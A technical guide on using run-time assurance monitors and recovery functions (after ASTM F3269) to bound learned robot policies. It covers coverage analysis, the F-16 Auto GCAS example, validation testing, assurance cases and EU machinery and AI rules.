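The standard distinguishes the predefined bounds, which are the limits of safe operation, from the trigger threshold, at which the monitor acts. The threshold lies inside the bounds and leaves room for the recovery. Any violation of the bounds counts as a failure of the RTA system.

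In the earlier safety plane example, the predefined bound is the plane 1,000 mm from the robot's base that no part of the load may pass. The trigger threshold is the 590 mm setting for the tool centre point.

ASTM describes four scenarios, which would look like this in the cell:

- **Scenario a.** The policy keeps the tool centre point within 590 mm and stays in control.
- **Scenario b.** The tool crosses the threshold and the recovery function takes over. The arm returns inside the threshold, and the policy resumes.
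- **Scenario c.** The tool crosses the threshold, and the arm brakes and stays at, say, 750 mm. It does not return to normal operation, but nothing has passed the bound.
- **Scenario d.** The arm crosses the threshold and stops too late, perhaps because its brakes are worn. The load passes 1,000 mm, so the RTA system has failed.

Most robot stops after a limit violation follow scenario c, because the arm waits for an operator. A stop under SSM can follow scenario b if the robot restarts by itself once the person has left. The standard counts scenario c as safe operation, though a production manager may regard it as a failure. It still recommends designing the recovery to return control to the complex function where possible and desirable.

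Both the threshold and the bounds may change during operation. For example, a speed limit that depends on how far away a person is would be a changing threshold. According to the standard, such thresholds can be imprecise and may need an extra margin, because the monitor continually recalculates them from measurements that contain errors.

### Working out the coverage of a robot cell

Coverage is the set of operating conditions in which both a suitable monitor and a suitable fallback are available. ASTM gives a formula for it, which in simpler notation is:

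coverage = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Each R is the set of conditions in which one recovery function can keep the system safe, and each M is the set in which one monitor can detect misbehaviour. The symbol ∪ combines sets, and ∩ keeps only the conditions that belong to both. The designer has to show each ability in advance, through design-time assurance, and may use the RTA system only within the resulting coverage. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that a designer who finds a gap has to add a monitor or a recovery function, or forbid operation there.

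Suppose a policy-driven arm carries 2 kg parts from a bin to a tray, at up to 1.0 m/s and up to 1.2 m above the floor. A person sometimes works next to it. The robot monitors speed, position and contact force, and its only recovery function is a protective stop.

| What the policy might do | Does a monitor detect it? | Does a stop prevent the harm? | Inside coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the tool faster than 1.0 m/s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
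| Trap a hand against the tray | Yes | Not fully, because the hand stays trapped | No |
| Start a powered screwdriver in the wrong place | No | Yes, if the stop also cuts its power | No |
| Open the gripper too early | No | No, because the part keeps falling | No |

Overspeed is inside coverage because the monitor measures tool speed and braking removes the danger. This holds only under conditions where the integrator has shown that the arm stops in time. If the stopping tests used loads up to 5 kg and the policy picks up 8 kg, overspeed with that load is outside coverage.

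Early release is not covered, because it has neither a safety monitor nor a recovery function. A sensor that detects open gripper fingers would supply only the monitor. But the standard also allows the monitor to check the complex function's output before it takes effect. The gripper interlock described earlier works this way, and it supplies both.

The interlock would still not cover a part that slips out of a poor grip, because the policy never sent a release command to block. Unless the integrator finds another monitor and fallback, they can only restrict operation, for example by keeping people out from under the arm.

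The formula can mislead an integrator who applies it to all hazards at once. With a finger sensor as the monitor and the protective stop as the recovery function, the arm's position 1.2 m above the floor would appear in both sets, even though stopping the arm does not prevent harm from a dropped part. It is safer to work out coverage separately for each hazard, checking whether the fallback prevents the harm that the monitor detects.

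### Requirements and recommendations

The standard uses "shall" for what a designer must do to comply, which includes the rules on assurance, timing and coverage. It uses "should" for recommended good practice, which includes the advice on false alarms, rapid switching and poor complex functions.

The assured components need a level of assurance that matches the hazard. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the designer gives the components around the complex function the assurance level that the function's task would require. If the task would need level A, the highest in aviation, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function need it too. A robot integrator likewise has to choose the performance level from the harm the policy could cause, however well the policy did in trials. Nagarajan and colleagues also cite a 2016 study that proposed giving partial credit for assurance work already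 done on the complex function, but IEC 61508 is stricter about unassessed control systems.

The designer must quantify every delay from the sensor input to the completed recovery. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), which marks its changes from the 2017 edition, shows that the earlier text counted an input delay, a decision delay, a delay before the recovery function acts, and the time until the recovery is complete. In a robot cell, these might be 60 milliseconds for the scanner, 20 for the safety controller, 20 for the drives to begin braking, and 300 for the arm to stop. Someone who timed only the braking would miss the first 100 milliseconds, during which a person walks 16 cm.

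Under the standard, the designer should set the threshold to give an acceptable false-alarm rate and write that rate into the system's specification. The standard does not give a figure. An integrator could specify, for example, at most one nuisance stop in 14 hours of operation, which would make that limit a condition of acceptance. According to the 2017 ASTM text, false alarms reduce both efficiency and users' confidence, and repeated recoveries during one mission may indicate that the complex function is not working properly.

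The designer should prevent chattering, which is frequent switching between the complex function and the recovery function. Suppose an arm stops when a person comes within 1.42 m and restarts as soon as they move farther away. Someone shifting their weight at that distance could stop and restart the arm several times a minute. The arm could instead wait to restart until the person has been at least 1.6 m away for two seconds.

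ASTM advises designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function. For a robot, this rules out installing a barely tested policy and relying on the monitor to stop it, because the monitor does not protect against hazards outside its coverage.

Two further requirements apply well to robots. The designer must ensure that failures in the assured components are detected and handled, and that a recovery is available when the monitor selects it. Regular brake tests serve both purposes. If there are several recovery functions, the monitor needs a priority scheme for choosing between them. Suppose someone leans through a light curtain and the arm clamps their hand. Tripping the light curtain requires the arm to stand still, while exceeding the force limit may require it to back away, so the integrator has to decide beforehand which response takes priority.

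### Automatic collision avoidance on the F-16

The standard's first worked example is a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. One such system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), is used on US Air Force F-16 fighters. It is meant to prevent accidents in which a working aircraft flies into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented or unconscious. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

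In this example, the complex function is the pilot, who is trained and licensed but can still faint in a tight turn. Auto GCAS continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with an onboard terrain map. If that path is about to touch the terrain, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at more than 8 g. His aircraft fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds before the system recovered it. The article also lists three requirements in order of priority:

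1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must let the pilot fly low, use weapons and fly in close formation, and act only when a collision would otherwise follow.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must manoeuvre automatically to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

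Preventing collisions comes last, although it is the reason the system exists. An Air Force Magazine interview with Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, gives the reason. F-16s had previously received six warning systems, yet the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. The warnings often came too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off. They were also useless to an unconscious pilot, and the unchanged accident rate does not show which of the two problems mattered more.

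Burns's team therefore wanted a system that was free of nuisance activations and could fly the recovery itself. In test dives, pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The team designed Auto GCAS to take over with only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left, which is too late for the pilot but early enough for the computer. The pilot can still disable it.

A simple calculation supports the order of priorities. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of these fatal accidents. If pilots switched it off for half their flights, and those flights were as dangerous as the rest, it would prevent only 49%. A system that prevented 80% but always stayed on would save more lives.

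The test programme ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries, none of which failed. If the tests resembled real emergencies, this supports a failure rate below about 0.18% per recovery at 95% confidence.

Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to the latest public count. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a news report of 2 December, attributes the count to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division and adds that Israel will install the system on its own F-16s. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives the same totals for the period since late 2014 on its undated page *Auto GCAS*. The company has a commercial interest in these figures, and they exclude crashes that the system failed to prevent. Still, when an aircraft recovers while its pilot is unconscious,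 the recovery is hard to explain without the system.

Auto GCAS has coverage gaps too. After a fatal crash in Taiwan of an F-16 without the system, a former F-16 instructor warned in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) against assuming that it would have saved the pilot. He explained that Auto GCAS takes data from the aircraft's mission computer and cannot act if that computer fails.

### An autopilot that keeps learning

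Another of the standard's examples is closer to a learned policy. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a machine-learning autopilot that keeps learning in flight to fly better. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the safety monitor switches to an assured recovery function. The pilot is a second backup and can disengage the autopilot or take the controls.

The assured components enforce the same bounds before and after each change to the autopilot, so the design does not depend on what the autopilot has learned. One stated aim of the 2021 edition is to let designers upgrade a complex function after certification with little recertification. The comparable upgrade for a robot is retraining its policy, but whether the original approval still holds afterward depends on more than the bounds.

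A person is a much weaker second backup in a robot cell than in an aircraft. A pilot at altitude often has some time to react. If a worker needs one second to notice a bad movement and press the emergency stop, an arm moving at 1.0 m per second travels a metre before it starts to brake.

The standard's other examples include an adaptive neural network controller with a human safety pilot, and a cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves an approved area. The drone is the closest to a robot with a safety plane, because its monitor needs only the aircraft's position. Ending a flight is a far more drastic recovery than stopping a robot arm, and is acceptable only because the drone flies over unpopulated land.

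### How well the comparison holds for robots

Recovery is easier for a robot than for an aircraft. A fixed arm can usually stop, and standing still is safe in most situations. Most robot cells need only a few kinds of stop. An aircraft has to keep flying, so its recovery function must work at every speed and attitude at which it might take over. A recovery manoeuvre can also create a new danger. According to Air Force Magazine, a pull-up could take an F-16 into the path of another aircraft. A companion system for avoiding other aircraft therefore chooses among nine manoeuvres, and the developers had to set priorities between the two systems.

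Predicting danger is harder for a robot. Auto GCAS can wait until the last second to intervene because terrain is mapped and doesn't move. A person beside a robot arm can turn and reach towards it at any moment, so the robot's monitor has to allow for the worst movement the person could make and intervene much earlier, which causes some nuisance stops.

For this reason, an integrator should not copy the whole order of priorities. "Do no harm" still applies, since a stop should not drop a load or leave a hand trapped, but "do not interfere" should not rank above "prevent collisions" in a factory. A pilot bears most of the risk of a late intervention and also gains from the freedom to fly low, whereas in a factory the company gains from fewer stops and the worker next to the arm bears the risk. The integrator therefore has to reduce nuisance stops by improving the motion or the layout, and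 leave the protective distance unchanged.

The two kinds of monitor also differ in how much of the danger they cover. Auto GCAS deals with one type of accident, but that type caused three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. A robot's speed and zone limits act directly only on impact and crushing. The remaining hazards may be minor for an arm that moves cardboard boxes, but they may be most of the risk for one that handles blades or hot parts.

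The flight record also provides little evidence about frequent interventions. Twelve saves in about twelve years is about one a year across a fleet of more than 600 aircraft, whereas a policy may reach its limits every day. The 1,670 test recoveries are better evidence because they averaged 16 per flight.

### What the FAA and EASA have accepted

When ASTM prepared the 2021 edition, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions. ASTM's marked-up text shows that in the first edition, from 2017, it expected the practice to become an acceptable means of compliance, though not the only one. In the second edition, ASTM deleted that statement and anticipated only that the practice would provide a way to accept functions that are hard to certify.

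The FAA can accept an industry standard by public notice. It did this for another ASTM standard, F3586-22, in *Accepted Means of Compliance; Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft*, with some additions of its own. There is no known comparable notice for F3269, so it is not established that the FAA generally accepts the standard. The agency may have agreed to its use for individual aircraft, and FAA staff helped write the 2021 edition, but neither would be general acceptance.

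The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has approached the matter through rules for AI. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes proposal 2025-07, which contains guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this framework to particular areas of aviation. An EASA outline also lists acceptable means of compliance among the intended results. A proposal is not yet an accepted means of compliance, and it is not established that EASA accepts F3269.

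The European framework may also be narrower than the ASTM examples. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA states that it will initially limit how critical an AI system may be and restrict adaptive or continuous learning. The autopilot that learns in flight might therefore not qualify at first, even with an assured monitor. A robot policy whose weights stay fixed after training would avoid the restriction on learning, but aviation approval has no legal force for factory machinery. An integrator can cite F3269 as a published engineering method, but not as proof that a regulator has accepted a learned function because a monitor bounds it.

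## Making the case for acceptance and keeping it valid after changes

An integrator cannot rely on a regulator's general approval of monitored learned functions, so each installation needs its own structured argument that the cell is acceptably safe. This argument, called an assurance case, divides that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, explains why following the standards may not be enough where AI affects safety. Developers build AI with methods very different from those the safety standards recommend, so the assurance case needs other arguments. The guidance bases that case on ten "pillars", including hazard analysis, data, security, human factors and maintenance. If a certified monitor bounds the policy, much of the case can be about the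 monitor rather than the policy.

### Who decides and who signs

In Europe, several parties have to be satisfied with a robot cell, and they sign for different things.

| Who | What they sign or issue | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot manufacturer | Declaration of incorporation | The bare arm and its safety functions, for no particular job |
| Integrator | Declaration of conformity | The finished cell, including the tool, the parts and the policy |
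| Employer | Workplace risk assessment | How staff use, clean and maintain the cell |
| Independent assessor | Report or certificate | Only what the law or the contract asked the assessor to examine |
| Authority | Usually nothing in advance | It can demand the documents, order changes or stop the cell |

The company that trained the policy may not appear in this table. If it is a separate supplier, the integrator is still responsible for what the policy does in the cell. The contract should therefore name the exact policy version, state the conditions it was trained for, and forbid remote updates without the integrator's consent.

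Roles can also change after delivery. ISO notes in Part 2 of the robot standard that a user can take on any of the other roles. An employer that retrains the policy or builds a new gripper is doing an integrator's work and needs the same evidence an integrator would.

### Five claims and their evidence

The argument for a policy-driven cell needs at least five claims.

| Claim | Main evidence | Can the policy undermine it? |
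|---|---|---|
| The list of hazards is complete | Hazard lists in the standard, independent reviews, trial records | Yes, by doing something nobody listed |
| A safety function or another measure bounds each hazard | A table that matches every hazard to its measure | Yes, if the measure relies on a certain path, grip or object |
| The limits are right | Stopping tests and distance calculations | Only indirectly, through the load, the tool or brake wear |
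| The monitor is independent | Fault injection and attempts to change its settings | Only if the interface gives the policy a way in |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Drop rates, severity, and how often people are nearby | Yes, directly |

The integrator can check whether a piece of evidence depends on the policy by imagining the policy replaced with a program that sends the worst possible commands. A measured braking angle would stay the same, but a record of 10,000 gentle placements would become worthless. Evidence that depends on the policy may still be useful, but it applies only to the policy version that produced it.

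Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete, but two teams working separately can estimate how much is missing. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 36, and 30 are on both lists. Together they have found 46. If the teams worked independently, the estimated total is:

40 × 36 ÷ 30 = 48

About two hazards would then be missing. The true number is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same hazards. Including the operators and cleaners in one team helps.

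The table of hazards and measures should cover more than the safety functions. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) notes that malfunctions outside the protective mechanisms can also be critical to safety, and concludes that assessing every function is reasonable. For a policy, the table should therefore have separate entries for choosing, gripping, carrying and releasing an object.

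No fixed number defines acceptable risk. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) describes tolerable risk as a level that people accept in a given context, based on the current state of the art. If other companies routinely put a simple barrier between the arm and people's feet, an integrator will find it hard to defend a cell without one. Average success rates from simulation, like those Fraunhofer IKS used for its AI Safety Envelope, can support a claim that the risk is tolerable but cannot replace measurements in the cell.

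### Validation tests

Part 2 of the robot standard has a clause on verifying the settings of safety functions and an annex on validation methods. For a policy-driven cell, four tests provide much of the evidence. The integrator should write down each test's pass criterion before starting.

**Exceeding every limit through the policy's interface.** A test program runs on the policy's computer in place of the policy and sends commands along the same route. It tries to exceed each limit on joints, tool speed, position, orientation and force, in every limit set. The integrator runs the tests once with any shield or speed-scaling software on and once with it off, because that software might otherwise keep the monitor from ever being triggered. If the standard controller rejects excessive commands, the integrator can temporarily lower the safety limit, for instance to 100 mm per second, and command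 150 mm per second. The cell passes if the robot always stops within the distance used to set the limits. Afterwards, the integrator restores the settings and checks that the safety checksum matches the accepted one.

During acceptance testing, the test program sends the controller a payload value that is too low and a tool length that is too short, as a faulty policy might. The controller should reject both values unless the limits already allow for such errors. The integrator then puts a block in the bin that is heavier than any approved part. The cell passes if a check outside the policy detects the block before the arm carries it away.

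**Stopping in the worst poses.** The integrator repeats the longest stops from the earlier measurements with the final tool and the heaviest part attached and the policy's computer connected. If an assessor watches only one test, it should probably be this one, because every protective distance depends on the result.

**Counting stops over a trial period.** Suppose the specification allows at most one nuisance stop in 14 hours. If stops occur independently, any of the following trials would show with 95% confidence that the system meets the specification.

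| Stops allowed in the trial | Length of trial | Chance that a policy with half the permitted rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 hours | 22% |
| 2 | 88 hours | 39% |
| 5 | 147 hours | 57% |

A short trial therefore rejects most good policies, which tempts people to repeat it. A policy that stops the arm exactly once in 14 hours has a 5% chance of passing one trial, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The written criterion must specify how many attempts count, which parts and lighting the trial covers, and that any retraining restarts the trial.

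The trial also needs separate safety criteria. It fails if there is even one violation that the monitor fails to stop, or any dangerous event that was not on the hazard list. The integrator should record drops, double picks and wrong objects as evidence about the remaining risk.

### A bin-picking policy behind a fence

Suppose a learned policy picks cut steel brackets from a bin and lays them on a conveyor. The brackets weigh up to 2 kg and have sharp corners. The arm moves at up to 2.0 m/s and carries them up to 1.2 m above the floor. It makes 300 picks an hour and drops one part in 1,000, or 1,800 a year. The policy in the earlier comparison with a fixed program had the same drop rate.

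A solid enclosure surrounds the cell. Its gate stays locked until the arm has stopped, and the cell has a restart interlock. During production, people could then be hurt only if something left the enclosure, somebody reached in, or the arm started while somebody was inside.

The integrator can deal with all of these without knowing anything about the policy's skill. A bracket that leaves the gripper at full speed and full height reaches the floor with at most:

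½ × 2 × 2.0² + 2 × 9.81 × 1.2 = 27.5 J

A panel will contain the bracket if it withstands a blow of that energy from the bracket's corner. The safety zones leave the arm enough room to stop before it reaches the panels. A tunnel over the conveyor prevents anyone from reaching the arm through the opening. Tests of the panels, gate lock, restart interlock and zones are enough to accept production with this policy, and would be enough even if the policy were much worse.

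The policy's behaviour still affects how often people enter the cell. If a worker goes in to pick up each dropped bracket, the gate lock and the restart procedure have to protect somebody 1,800 times a year, and staff have a reason to bypass them. A sloping tray that carries dropped brackets out of the cell makes most of these entries unnecessary.

### The same policy beside a worker

The company now removes the panel next to the conveyor so that a worker can inspect brackets and refill the bin while the arm runs. The policy, the arm and the safety controller have not changed.

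| Evidence from the fenced cell | Its value beside a worker |
|---|---|
| The monitor stops the arm whatever the policy commands | Still valid |
| The arm's measured stopping distances | Still valid, but the worker needs more space than before |
| The panels contain a thrown bracket | None on the open side |
| The policy passed the 147-hour trial | Little, because nobody appeared in the camera images |
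| The policy drops one bracket in 1,000 | Previously a production figure, now part of the injury estimate |

The old speed is the most obvious problem. With the same braking strength as in the earlier SSM example, an arm moving at 2.0 m/s needs 0.6 seconds to stop and must stay about 2.45 m away from the worker. At 0.25 m/s the required distance is 0.89 m, so the arm could work while the worker stands a metre away.

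PFL would not solve the problem, because the brackets have sharp corners. The policy might also mistake a gloved hand in the bin for a bracket and close the gripper on it. The earlier trial could not have revealed this, because no hands were in the bin.

With SSM, the arm stops before the worker can reach into the bin. The stop also has to keep the gripper from closing on a hand or releasing a bracket over the worker's feet. If the worker refills the bin ten times an hour and each refill takes 20 seconds, the arm loses about 200 seconds, or 5.6% of its working time. The integrator would have to repeat the trial with a person in the cell and show that the scanner covers everywhere that person could stand.

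It would probably be better to keep the fence and extend the conveyor so that the worker inspects the brackets outside it. Nearly all the original evidence would then remain valid. Working beside the arm would be easier to justify if the arm handled foam pads instead of brackets.

### AI in the standards as of October 2026

The default performance levels in Part 2 of the robot standard apply to safety functions regardless of which software commands the motion. IBF Solutions lists levels for stops and reduced speed, and PL d for the enabling function, which lets the arm move only while a person holds a switch. It equates PL d with SIL 2. An integrator should treat the defaults as requirements unless the fuller risk assessment justifies a different level, because ISO's contents list marks Annex C, on the performance of safety functions, as normative. IBF Solutions, however, calls the annex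 with these levels informative.

A neural network that detects people and triggers the protective stop would perform a safety function, so it would need SIL 2 by default. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that IEC 61508 does not recommend AI for SIL 2 or above, because AI can make software less predictable and harder to verify. The standard's table entry concerns AI that corrects faults, so it is narrower than this summary suggests. But ISO/IEC notes that some functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

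TR 5469 distinguishes between AI that performs a safety function and AI that controls equipment protected by a conventional safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) explains the six usage levels in TR 5469. At level A1, AI makes automatic decisions within the safety system. At level D, AI is not part of a safety function and cannot affect one, because the designer has separated the two and controlled the AI's behaviour. Engineers can then manage the risk with existing safety methods, even when they could not use those methods to verify the AI itself.

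Their own system forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels. Operators see the forecast, and an independent emergency shutdown closes the valves if the hydrogen concentration gets too high. A robot policy is harder to place at level D because it moves the machine itself. If it can change the payload setting or wear down the brakes, it affects the safety function. The independence tests therefore also provide the evidence for claiming level D.

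TR 5469 is informative and sets no requirements, but its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will. Part 1 covers both AI within safety functions and conventional safety functions around AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. BSI adds that the specification considers how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. The comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development, so an integrator cannot yet certify a cell to it.

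### The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which replaces the Machinery Directive, applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The EU listed the robot standard under the Directive in September 2026, so an integrator who delivers a cell after the changeover should check whether the standard is also listed under the Regulation.

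The Regulation requires an independent body to assess machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* notes that the rules also cover software that serves as a safety component. A person-detection network sold separately could therefore need such an assessment, while a bin-picking policy that only chooses motions would not need one under this requirement. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is open to dispute whether the term covers a network whose weights stay fixed after training.

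The Regulation still applies requirements to policies outside the safety function if they count as self-evolving. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. Certified zones are good evidence that the robot stays within its movement space, but they do not keep it to its task. A bin-picking robot could lift a worker's phone out of the bin without leaving its zones, so the integrator needs other measures, such as checking each object. The Regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations, including changes made during learning.

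The AI Act sets requirements for its own category of high-risk AI. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery out of the part of the Act where those requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

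The Omnibus also changes which AI counts as a safety component. AI counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or performance. A failure of the bin-picking policy endangers nobody while the robot is behind the fence, as long as the enclosure and its interlocks work. If the robot works beside a person, the same failure could make it drop a bracket on someone's foot, so the policy might count as a safety component even though nobody designed it to protect people.

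That alone would not make the policy high-risk, because the product must also require third-party assessment, and an ordinary robot cell usually does not. European law therefore treats AI that performs a safety function more strictly than AI supervised by a safety function. But that supervision keeps a policy out of the stricter category only if it covers the harm the policy could cause.

### What to recheck after a change

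IET recommends controlling the configuration of the whole system throughout its life, including data, the operating system, third-party libraries and development tools. The robot's safety checksum does not cover the policy's weights, so the integrator needs a second checksum for the policy and its software. The cell should not start automatic operation if that checksum differs from the accepted one.

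| Change | Evidence that usually stays valid | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Stopping distances, separation, independence | Choice of objects, grips, releases, carrying height, drop rate and stop rate |
| New tool | Independence of the safety processors | Tool and payload settings, monitored points, stops, edges, clamping, grip without power |
| New objects | Independence, and the limits if size and weight stay within the old maximum | Edges, temperature, contents, grip, energy of a dropped part |
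| New layout | Independence and the brakes' performance | Where people can stand, separation, clamping points, other machines, camera view |
| New software or computer | Stopping distances, if the safety settings are unchanged | Commands beyond every limit, accepted tool and payload data, network faults |

Several changes often happen at once. A new layout can alter the lighting, which can change the policy's behaviour even without retraining. New objects may require both a new gripper and new training. The integrator then has to combine the rows and test the final cell, because testing the old tool with the new policy and the new tool with the old policy could miss a problem.

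### Whether an unchanged envelope needs a new assessment

One position is that retraining needs no new assessment as long as the permitted envelope stays the same. The original case assumed that the policy might send any command, so it already covers the new policy's commands. The monitor's PFH does not change either, because the calculation already allowed for constant demands. ASTM similarly tried to make it possible to upgrade a complex function with little recertification. A further argument is that safety would suffer if every retraining required a full assessment, because companies would hesitate to correct known faults in a policy.

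The opposing position is that changed behaviour can alter both the residual hazards and people's exposure to them. Suppose the old policy carried brackets 0.4 m above the floor, although the zone allowed 1.2 m, and a retrained policy takes a faster route at 1.2 m. A dropped bracket now hits the floor with 23.5 J instead of 7.8 J, even though no limit has changed. The new policy might also fail more often, so the worker would approach the arm more often to intervene.

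This second argument is correct wherever the case relied on what the old policy happened to do. The disagreement shrinks as the integrator turns such behavior into limits. If a safety plane had capped the brackets' height at 0.4 m, no retraining could have raised them further. A new policy for the robot behind the fence needs little more than a check of its interface and of how often people have to enter. The integrator has to do more when the robot is beside the worker, reassessing every residual hazard that depends on the policy's choices.

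The integrator can agree on these checks with the employer before the first acceptance. A retraining plan might allow new weights for the same brackets, tool and layout if the retrained policy makes 3,000 picks without a drop. That test takes ten hours and would show with 95% confidence that the drop rate is below one in 1,000. The old weights should stay available in case the new ones fail.

Such a plan also matters legally. Under the Machinery Regulation, a substantial modification is a physical or digital change, made after delivery, that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The change must also create a new hazard or increase a risk, and require either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or new measures for stability or strength. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's obligations. An employer that retrains the bin-picker to pick knives, and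 has to add a guard and rewire the safety controller, would probably meet this definition. Retraining within the agreed plan would not, though the employer must still keep the workplace risk assessment up to date.

If a policy keeps learning during operation, the integrator has no fixed version to test. ISO/IEC warns that continuous improvement undermines verification and validation, because the behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. This may be tolerable behind a solid fence, where the safety case hardly depends on the behaviour. When the robot works beside a person, the policy should run with fixed weights while a copy learns elsewhere, and the copy should replace it only after passing the same tests.
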